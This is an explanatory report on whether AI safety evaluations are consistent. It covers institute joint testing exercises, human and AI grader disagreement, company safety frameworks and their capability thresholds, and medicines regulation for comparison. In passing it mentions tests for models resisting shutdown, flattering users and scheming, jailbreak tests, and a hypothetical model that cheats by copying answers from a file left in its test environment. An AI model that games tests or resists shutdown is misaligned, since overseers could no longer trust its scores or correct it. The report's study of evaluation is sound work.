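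Most changes made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Temperature did matter for one of the models. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier set of puzzles fell by about 39%. (Oddly, the list of key findings attributes the decline to Model F, and so does the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Even people who share the results can draw opposite conclusions from them.)

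The institutes tested only two models and a few variations, and the uncertainty was wide, so their results don't establish that settings rarely matter. Both models also failed about nine in ten attempts on the harder puzzles, so a bad setting could not have lowered those scores much further.

A flaw in a shared test can also affect every evaluator who uses it. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Another institute using the same files would probably have had the same problems, and the matching scores would have made the results look reliable.

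Allowing ten attempts per puzzle raises the same scoring problem as in the Osprey example. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, Model F had both successes and failures on 45, and Model E on 39. So for about half of the puzzles, whether a model counts as having solved them depends on whether one success is enough.

### Same models, different tests or rules

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models and published a report. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mainly for behaviour such as flattering users, resisting shutdown and helping with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mainly for how they handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks and questions that invite made-up answers, and for signs of scheming. Each company switched off some of its safeguards for the other's tests.

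This was a serious test of openness between competitors but a weak test of consistency, because each company used its own tests. Both said they weren't aiming for exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better. In one of OpenAI's tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and got more wrong. Whether that makes Claude safer depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, and the companies could disagree about that even if they agreed on every result.

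Evaluators who agree on the test may still score it differently if the model cheats. Suppose Osprey solves 15 of 50 hacking puzzles, but gets six of the answers from a file that somebody left in the test environment by mistake. Its score is 30% if those six count as successes and 18% if they count as failures. An evaluator could count them as failures because Osprey didn't do the work. But Osprey might have been able to, so an evaluator worried about underestimating it has a reason to count them as successes.

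### People who shared a guide

Unlike maths tests, many safety tests need somebody to judge a piece of text. In the second exercise, Singapore's institute collected the models' responses and wrote an annotation guide. People at the participating institutes then decided whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, and that the rest came from the evaluators.

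Some of the disagreements were close calls. When a prompt asked how a rogue agent had disabled copyright protections, a model gave similar lists of methods in English and French. The English evaluator thought the list was too vague to act on, but the French evaluator didn't. Other disagreements arose from where the evaluators worked. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright, so a prompt about copying the poem no longer involved anything illegal.

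The Korean team had four people review responses. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, and sometimes one changed their mind on seeing the same response again, which is called occasion noise. The team suggested replacing "acceptable" and "unacceptable" with several levels, which would at least distinguish small disagreements from large ones, although reviewers could disagree about levels too.

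The guide itself may have caused some of the trouble. Many responses began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. An AI model grading the same responses often accepted these, which Vij and colleagues count as its most common failing. But the Canadian annotator for Cantonese thought the guide allowed one such response, which warned against making fake videos of a public figure and then explained how to make them. The annotator followed the guide despite finding the rule questionable. Some of the AI grader's apparent mistakes might therefore be disagreements over what the guide meant or whether to follow it.

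Judging agents was harder. In the third exercise's fraud and leak tests, annotators read through everything an agent had done, and they sometimes disagreed about whether the task itself was harmful. For example, an agent that completed the task of sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it would pass if the annotator thought this was safe, and fail otherwise.

Annotators also differed in how readily they marked a case as impossible to assess. This can change the pass rate even when they agree about what the agent did. In Seah and colleagues' report, the Canadian team gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1% and the French team gives it as 60%, possibly because the French team left unassessable cases out of the total.

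### AI graders

AI models now do much of this grading because people are slow and expensive. In the second exercise, the AI grader and the human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. The highest rate was 18.9%, in Japanese. In the third exercise, the average disagreement rate was about 23% for one AI grader and 28% for another, according to UK AISI.

The models and tasks had changed, and agents are harder to judge, so the drop in agreement doesn't necessarily mean the graders got worse. Some of the earlier agreement may also have come from the AI grader's influence on annotators. The Japanese team pointed out that annotators in the second exercise could see its verdicts while making their own. Singapore moved those verdicts to a separate sheet for the third exercise.

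The Japanese team compared human and AI verdicts on 400 responses from each of two models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the AI grader also found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Agreement on acceptable or unacceptable | 90% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The AI grader missed 19 of Model 2's 30 bad responses, a higher share than for Model 1, so kappa is lower for Model 2 even though raw agreement is higher. A developer who relied on the grader would report that Model 1 gave unacceptable responses about 10% of the time, while people put the figure at 20%.

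The grader never rejected a response that people had accepted, so its rejections can be trusted. But it accepted about half of the bad responses for Model 1 and nearly two thirds for Model 2. Since screening is meant to catch bad responses, the Japanese team's view that the grader showed promise as a screening tool seems too generous.

Changing the grader can also change how safe a model appears. In the Farsi part of the third exercise, the two AI graders tended to make opposite mistakes on leaks of sensitive information. When they disagreed with the human verdict, Model C was too lenient about two thirds of the time, and Model D was too strict more than half the time. An evaluator who replaced C with D would probably have reported that the same agents were less safe. In most languages both graders were more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter.

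A single grader can also be inconsistent. One prompt in the second exercise was a request for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The AI grader accepted the English version, in which the hero was called Caleb, but judged that the Farsi version, in which he had an Afghan name, implicitly endorsed illegal weapons.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether human experts who share a profession and a rubric reach consistent judgements. They wrote prompts in which imaginary users described problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and eating disorders, with varying severity and directness. They then collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

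Three certified psychiatrists graded every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Two were the potential severity of harm and its likelihood. The other six were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and "boundaries", meaning how clear the response was about the limits of an AI. The rubric described each grade in detail. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales, grading practice examples and discussing their differences. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written each response, and produced 8,640 grades.

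The three psychiatrists agreed very little in their grades. The pooled intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in grades reflected differences between the responses. By a common convention, an ICC under 0.40 is poor. For single factors, it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' grades raised the pooled ICC to 0.525, which still rates only as fair.

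Much of the disagreement was systematic, with psychiatrist A grading higher than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On boundaries, A's grades averaged 3.8 and C's averaged 2.1. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

In interviews afterwards, C explained the low grades by saying that a response deserved a high one only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for the response to recommend professional help and not claim to be therapy. More generally, the three took different approaches, each recognisable in psychiatric practice. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and C stressed how differently a response might work in different cultures.

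Jafari and colleagues also report that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes would be most dangerous, though it is safer to say that suicide, self-harm and psychosis were all among the areas of greatest disagreement. The average deviation between the psychiatrists' grades was 0.602 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for those that might support suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 for those that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures was statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale.

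An ICC of 0.269 does not necessarily mean that experts can't agree on safety, because an ICC falls when the items being graded are similar, and these responses probably were. The psychiatrists' overall averages lay between 3.6 and 4.2, and their grades typically deviated from those averages by about half a point. The same three psychiatrists might have produced a much higher ICC if the set had included some very bad responses.

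The study also used the absolute-agreement ICC, so C's harshness lowered it. That harshness probably explains most of the very low ICC on boundaries, and the negative Krippendorff's alpha (−0.203) as well. C gave nearly every response the same grade, applying a standard that hardly any response met. Jafari and colleagues describe the negative alpha as one psychiatrist grading high when the others graded low, which would fit better if C had reacted to particular responses in the opposite way to A.

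The harm grades are hard to interpret because the study describes 5 as the best grade on every factor but later treats high harm grades as meaning more harm. C gave the highest harm grades, which could mean that C thought the responses were more dangerous than the other two psychiatrists did, or less. All three psychiatrists also gave nearly the same grade for the severity of harm as for its likelihood (the correlation was 0.91), which suggests that they based both grades on a general sense of danger.

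Finally, mental health may be an unusually difficult subject. Psychiatrists often disagree about real patients. In field trials of the American diagnostic manual, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. In this study, they saw only a single response and had to imagine the person reading it, and B said another psychiatrist might imagine a different person. With only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, one unusual grader could have a large effect on the results. None of them graded anything without the rubric, so it may have improved their agreement considerably even though they still disagreed widely.

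The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some of the four models than others. Their grades for boundaries deviated by 0.92 points on GPT-5's responses and 0.76 on Grok-4's. A rubric that works well on one model may therefore not work as well on another.

### Asking a narrower question

The psychiatrists had difficulty partly because they had to decide for themselves what the danger was. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) largely removes that task. It takes a record of an AI agent at work, stops it at a risky moment and asks a model what it would think and do next. In one scenario, a user wants a computer shut down at midnight, and the agent discovers that the computer is running an intensive-care monitor.

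The graders separately judge how well the agent recognised the risk, what kind of action it took, and whether that action was safe. To judge safety, they get a written explanation of the danger in that scenario and need only decide whether the action avoids it. They can ignore any other security or privacy rules that might apply. Under this system, the Network's annotators wouldn't have had to argue about the doctor, because the explanation would have settled the matter in advance.

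Shang and colleagues use a panel of AI graders, take the majority verdict and check the labels against human annotations. Graders should agree more easily on a question like this than on whether a response is empathetic enough. But somebody else has chosen the danger they assess, and if the explanation misses a more serious one, all the graders may miss it too. The headline figures also exclude answers on which the panel reached no majority, which are likely to be the hardest cases.

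Even with reliable labels, two evaluators could report very different levels of safety by choosing different scenarios. The leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user had asked, and in 27–40% when there was none.

### A defect or a dispute?

Benchmark developers disagree about what low agreement between evaluators means. Some see it as a flaw in the benchmark that should be fixed by improving the questions or the rubric. Others see it as a sign that people disagree about what safety means, in which case a rubric that produces perfect agreement may hide that disagreement.

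The recommendations from the joint exercises mostly fit the first view. Seah and colleagues recommend resolving ambiguities in tasks before grading, writing pass and fail criteria that don't overlap, and giving graders task-specific instructions. Some of the disagreements do seem to come from simple defects. In one Korean case, evaluators differed over whether a model had revealed a secret phrase because the test's question didn't specify that "4ever" was equivalent to "F0r3v3r".

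Jafari and colleagues take the second view. They doubt that more discussion would have led the psychiatrists to agree, since the psychiatrists had already trained together and could each give a coherent reason for their grades. People who agree after a long discussion might also only be going along with the group.

The evidence that the psychiatrists had a real dispute is weaker than the researchers suggest. Ninety minutes of calibration isn't long, and people can often give coherent reasons for their grades afterwards, even when those grades came partly from a misunderstanding. The researchers could have shown the psychiatrists each other's reasons and then had them grade new responses independently. Any disagreement that remained would have been much better evidence of a real dispute. The researchers accept that further calibration might have helped.

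Both views can be right about the same rubric item. A and C would probably agree on whether a response says it comes from an AI, since anyone can check by reading it. Evaluators would answer much more consistently if a rubric included this question, but they could still disagree about whether a response that doesn't say so deserves a low grade. C worried about isolated users who might have nobody else to consult, while A judged the response by what an AI can reasonably do in a single reply.

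Averaging the grades doesn't resolve the disagreement either. If A gives a response 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which reflects neither A's standard nor C's. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging is a policy choice, though it looks neutral. They suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, reporting grades separately for each approach, and handling a response more cautiously when experts disagree about it. This could work well for deciding which conversations need human review. It is less helpful to a developer who has one model to release by a set date, and who will have to choose between A's standard and C's or find someone else to make that choice.

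## AI developers under common commitments

Osprey's developer would make that choice under a safety framework it wrote itself. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul each promised to publish such a framework, so they might make similar decisions about similar models. This is hard to check directly, because a company normally applies its thresholds only to its own models, and calculating a kappa requires two verdicts on the same model. But the frameworks are public, so anyone can check whether a finding that crosses one company's threshold would also cross another's.

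### What the frameworks share

By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, checked them for nine elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven include measures against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to tests that bring out a model's full abilities. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 contain all nine elements.

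So the companies follow a common outline, but METR recorded only whether each element was present. For example, METR counted xAI as having capability thresholds, although xAI's framework says it "may utilize" them.

The companies also watch for different dangers. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind adds manipulation and misalignment, Meta covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. This would matter for Osprey, whose developer is worried about cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had thresholds for cyberattacks in 2025. Anthropic had promised to keep investigating the danger but had set no threshold, because it did not yet know where to set one or which safeguards to require. The same result could therefore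 have triggered mandatory safeguards at OpenAI and further study at Anthropic.

### A shared threshold for biology

The companies have come closest to agreement on biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among the Forum's members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). A model reaches the threshold if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

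The Forum is an industry association, so it has some interest in reporting that its members agree. The companies also did not reach this agreement independently. Anthropic (2026) noted, when announcing a new version of its policy, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first. Still, six competitors now worry about roughly the same event, which is more than the Seoul commitments required of them.

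A one-sentence consensus hides differences between the definitions. The table gives five definitions as they stood in 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company and level | Who gets the help | What it lets them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Create or obtain CBRN weapons, and deploy them | Online resources of 2023 |
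| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon, Critical Capability Threshold | People who are not experts in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other public research and tools |
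| Microsoft, High (one of two routes) | People of medium skill, such as a science education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Tools and information currently available |

The help usually has to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum admits that nobody has defined these words. Developers must use their own judgement, and the Forum expects this to make comparisons between organisations harder. It is also unclear which combination of tests would show that a model had reached the threshold.

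The wording changes quickly too. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold referred to a low-resourced actor becoming substantially more able to cause a mass-casualty event. By December, it referred to low- to medium-resourced actors and expected harm.

### Translating a finding

Suppose Osprey is also good at biology, and its developer asks science graduates to attempt the steps in making a known biological weapon. 10% succeed with the tools of 2021, 20% with the online resources of 2023, 40% with today's best public tools, and 50% with Osprey.

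Osprey therefore adds 40 percentage points over OpenAI's baseline, 30 over Anthropic's and 10 over Amazon's. If all three companies considered 20 points significant, Osprey would exceed that threshold at OpenAI and Anthropic but not at Amazon. The companies would reach different verdicts even though they agreed on every experimental result and on the threshold.

Public tools rarely get worse, so a model that adds a lot to those available in 2023 will also add a lot to those available in 2021. On this point, a positive finding at Anthropic would also hold at OpenAI, but the reverse might not be true.

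Anthropic's definition of CBRN-3 includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's definition of High covers only creating it. A model that helped with production but not with release could reach High without reaching CBRN-3. A model that helped people build a radiological weapon could reach CBRN-3 without reaching any OpenAI threshold, because OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats among the areas that need more research. High therefore doesn't imply CBRN-3, but a CBRN-3 finding about a biological or chemical weapon probably implies High, provided that the two companies mean about the same thing by "significantly" and "meaningful".

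Google DeepMind's level requires information that the experiment can't supply. Expected harm depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how much damage each success would do. If ten people a year tried, an increase of 40 percentage points in their success rate would mean four more successes a year. If one person tried every ten years, the same increase would mean one more success every 25 years. Two evaluators could accept the same experiment and still disagree about whether the model had reached the level, because they had different estimates of the number of attempts or the damage from each success.

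xAI's threshold cannot be translated into the other companies' thresholds. xAI will release a model if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures how often the model agrees to help, whereas the other companies' thresholds concern how much it could help. Osprey might refuse 97% of these questions and so pass at xAI, yet be rated High at OpenAI because of what it can do with its safeguards off.

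Developers also use the word "critical" differently when naming their levels. OpenAI reserves "Critical" in biology for a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can complete the whole process of making a threat without human help. At Microsoft, a model can also reach Critical by making it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop a known weapon, which is close to OpenAI's High. Amazon and Google DeepMind include "critical" in the names of all their capability thresholds.

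Anthropic's higher threshold in 2025, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A model could reach it by speeding up an existing process, without contributing anything novel or reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic now uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2, and CB-2 is closer to OpenAI's Critical because it concerns novel weapons. But according to its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, so even its own verdicts from before and after that date may not be comparable.

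### Replacing a researcher or assisting one

Automated AI research is a harder case because companies define it by comparison with their own staff. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which requires a model to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

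OpenAI's High level requires a model to have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. A model that can't replace a junior researcher, because someone has to step in occasionally, might still be as useful as that assistant. Anthropic's negative verdict therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would have been below High at OpenAI. It probably shows that the model was below Google DeepMind's automation level, which requires a model to replace, at about the same cost, any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities.

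The companies also set thresholds for the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's 2026 policy sets its threshold at two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it sustains five times the 2024 pace for several months, or if it is a superhuman AI researcher. Google DeepMind's threshold is progress that accelerates "substantially" from historical rates. If progress tripled, it would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's threshold for speed, and Google DeepMind would have to decide what "substantially" means.

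Using numbers didn't remove all the ambiguity either. Some readers pointed out that Anthropic's text could mean doubling the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. These can be very different, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress.

### What follows from a finding

Companies that agree on a finding may still respond to it differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that most frameworks use two thresholds. The first is a capability that would be dangerous without safeguards. Once a model reaches it, the company applies the second by deciding whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. The standards for this decision are even vaguer than the capability thresholds. OpenAI's safeguards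 must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon's must "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft's must "effectively reduce" potential harms. Several frameworks also allow a company to consider its competitors' safeguards.

In 2025, a positive finding had similar consequences at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI would not release a model that had reached the High threshold without sufficient safeguards, and a model that reached Critical also needed them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment only if a model was far enough below the thresholds or had ASL-3 protections, a stricter set that included filters to block dangerous requests and answers.

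Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now has two sets of safeguards: those Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do, and a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than "hard commitments", and will grade its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, it is to publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger and addresses any gap between its safeguards and its industry recommendations. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

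For the more ambitious safeguards, finding that an Anthropic model has crossed a threshold now leads to a recommendation and a published account of the gap. In 2025, an outsider who learned of such a finding could look up what Anthropic had to do before releasing the model. That is harder now, although the reports may reveal more about the company's reasoning than the old rules did. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

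Anthropic had hoped that thresholds would help the industry agree about risks, and it made the change partly because it found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time such studies finish.

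Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by activating ASL-3 protections for relevant models as a precaution in May 2025. Such precautions can make decisions more consistent than the ratings behind them. If one evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed the threshold and another thinks 70%, they disagree about whether it probably has, but both would apply safeguards under a rule that requires them unless a crossing can be ruled out. This rule is easiest to follow when safeguards are inexpensive. Anthropic described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, but warned that one company might be unable to implement the strongest protections alone.

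### Twelve frameworks on one scale

The companies' own verdicts are hard to compare, so some outsiders have graded the frameworks instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same 12 frameworks for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. It uses 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The criteria are adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

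Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher gave the initial scores in three of the areas, and another gave those for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency between companies, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent with each other. But only one person scored each item at the start, so the process doesn't show how often two people using the rubric separately would have agreed.

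Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores reflect an aspirational standard as well as weak frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk management is young. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the result doesn't cover the 2026 rewrite. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, but a reader may want to give that score less weight.

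The "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion, is more informative about consistency. It is 54%, 20 points higher than Anthropic's score, so weaker frameworks must do better than the strongest one on some criteria. Companies that made the same promises in Seoul have developed different parts of their frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the companies used discretionary wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. They scored such phrases lower than firm commitments because outsiders can't predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether it followed through. METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, but if a framework says only that a company "may consider" halting, two equally careful companies could make opposite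 decisions. METR also found some form of accountability in all 12 frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of them 0% for involving internal auditors.

The study is biased towards what companies publish, so a company with excellent unpublished practices would score badly and one that ignored its own detailed promises would score well. The criteria also reward having a process, regardless of its quality, so a company could get credit for defining a threshold that was far too high.

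### Meta and Google DeepMind

Evaluators who score companies can disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta.

Stelling and colleagues reply that the scorecards complement each other because they measure different things. Their own scorecard covers only the frameworks, whereas the others also consider evidence such as safety research and model cards, the documents that companies publish about individual models. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments to work out how its models could cause harm and to monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

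This is a convincing explanation for much of the gap in Meta's scores. In the ESG study's terms, the difference is one of scope, and a company could easily have a decent framework and little published safety research. It also means that the matching 20% for Google DeepMind is a coincidence. But the reply doesn't show that the two scorecards would agree if they covered the same evidence. Both teams could test this by scoring only the frameworks. If scope is the whole explanation, most of Meta's 16-point gap should disappear.

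SaferAI ranked Meta first by such a small margin that differences in scope aren't needed to explain it. Meta's published scores for the four areas average 21.25%, and Google DeepMind's average 20.5%. Google DeepMind scored higher on treating risks, 27% to Meta's 20%. If that area counted twice, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21%. Weight mattered little in the ESG study overall, but it can decide the order of two companies whose scores are this close.

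### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines companies' conduct as well as their policies. Fifteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The paper divides the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. It gives a company 1 on an indicator if the company's own public documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. It uses evidence up to the end of 2024.

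Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. However, if both scorers awarded points at about the final average rate of 53%, they would have agreed on about half the items by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.51. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, including uncertainty about how a commitment applied to a particular company. Since two researchers on the same project disagreed about a quarter of the time when looking for evidence of the same promise, 16 companies with different businesses probably did not all understand the promises in the same way.

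OpenAI had the highest total, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The averages also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
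| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for weight security, six points apart, because it lists Palantir at 0% on this commitment in the text and 100% in the tables.

The highest average, for marking AI-generated audio and images, is also misleading. Eight of the 16 companies didn't make models that produce such content and received full scores by default. The other eight averaged 84%.

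The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Shared guidance from the Forum may have helped, but the members are also large AI developers to which the commitments clearly applied. Membership was largely enough to earn one of the 30 points, though that explains little of the 33-percentage-point gap.

Eight companies appear in both this study and SaferAI's, and the two studies rank them similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. Both put OpenAI and Anthropic at the top and Cohere at the bottom, so outside scorers can agree fairly well about which companies do more, even when they use different rubrics. But with only eight companies, two or three changes in the order would alter the correlation considerably. The scores themselves are very different, with OpenAI getting 83% in one study and 33% in the other.

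### Breaking a commitment or reading it differently

A score of zero from Wang and colleagues can mean that a company broke its promise, understood the promise differently, or kept it without telling the public. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their weights or detect disloyal employees. The low score for weight security is therefore weak evidence that companies neglected it.

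Some cases are differences of interpretation. Meta claimed that it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that it covered AI systems. Both companies had done something relevant, and the disagreement is about whether it was enough. A promise to "protect children" leaves even more room for interpretation. Meta got the point for that commitment because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

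Other cases look more like plain failures. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. They also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. It is hard to interpret these promises in a way that means the companies kept them, unless perhaps they intended to do so later.

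Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy, published in October 2024, contains an example of each kind. The company had completed one round of tests three days after the end of a three-month interval, and counted this as falling short. It had also replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without changing the policy itself, which the text could be read as requiring. Anthropic resolved that ambiguity in the new version and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, so the same delay would no longer be a breach.

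A company can also change the text before it commits to anything. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published that August, left the thresholds out. Because they had appeared only in a draft, xAI didn't break or reinterpret a commitment. But outsiders lost a threshold they could have used to compare its decision on Grok 4 with another company's decision about a similar model.

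## Medicines regulators that share guidelines and decide separately

Medicines agencies regularly judge the same drugs, whereas AI companies rarely have to judge each other's models. A company that wants to sell a new drug in both the United States and Europe has to convince the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) separately, and it usually sends them much the same evidence. The two agencies have shared guidelines for more than thirty years.

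Medicines regulators don't normally test drugs themselves. The company runs the trials and each agency studies the results, much as the evaluators in the proposed trial of guidelines would all read the same case files. Comparing agencies therefore shows how far they agree on conclusions and decisions, but not whether they would get the same results if each ran its own tests.

### What the agencies have harmonised

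The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes the shared guidelines. Regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded it in 1990, partly to spare companies from repeating trials for each country. ICH has issued about 70 guidelines, and more than 700 experts contribute to its work (FDA, *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines*, 2024). It had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, 2026). Hong Kong became the 20th regulatory member that November (*HK joins int'l drug standards body*, 2026).

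The guidelines apply long before an agency sees a drug. One sets out how to design clinical studies in general, and another, on "good clinical practice", covers how to run them, protect participants and keep reliable data. A third covers trials run in several regions at once and is meant to help several agencies accept the same data, according to *ICH endorses new Working Groups on Clinical Trials*. The protocol, which fixes a trial's methods in advance, now also has a standard electronic format. Finally, the company puts its evidence into a "common technical document", an application file whose format regulators in all ICH regions accept.

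ICH has even standardised the part of the file in which the company sets out the drug's benefits and risks. But it does not tell agencies how to weigh them, or how sure an agency must be that a drug works. Each agency applies its own country's law and makes its own decision. (In Europe, the EMA only makes a recommendation, and the European Commission takes the final decision.)

Members have less freedom over the guidelines than over their decisions about drugs. They agree on each guideline by consensus and then "are expected to implement" it, according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*. The FDA reissues each guideline as its own guidance and may make only minor editorial changes, because every ICH party would have to approve anything more. However, FDA guidance doesn't legally bind companies or the FDA.

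Other countries give the same guidelines more force. The Egyptian Drug Authority (2026) adopted ICH's guidelines on manufacturing quality as "binding technical references". China revised its rules on drug trials to fit the latest guideline on good clinical practice. According to Mondaq's *China Revises Good Clinical Practice Rules*, China put only some of the requirements into the rules and left the operational detail to the guideline. ICH guidelines are therefore voluntary in that no country has to join ICH, but a regulator that has joined is under real pressure to use them.

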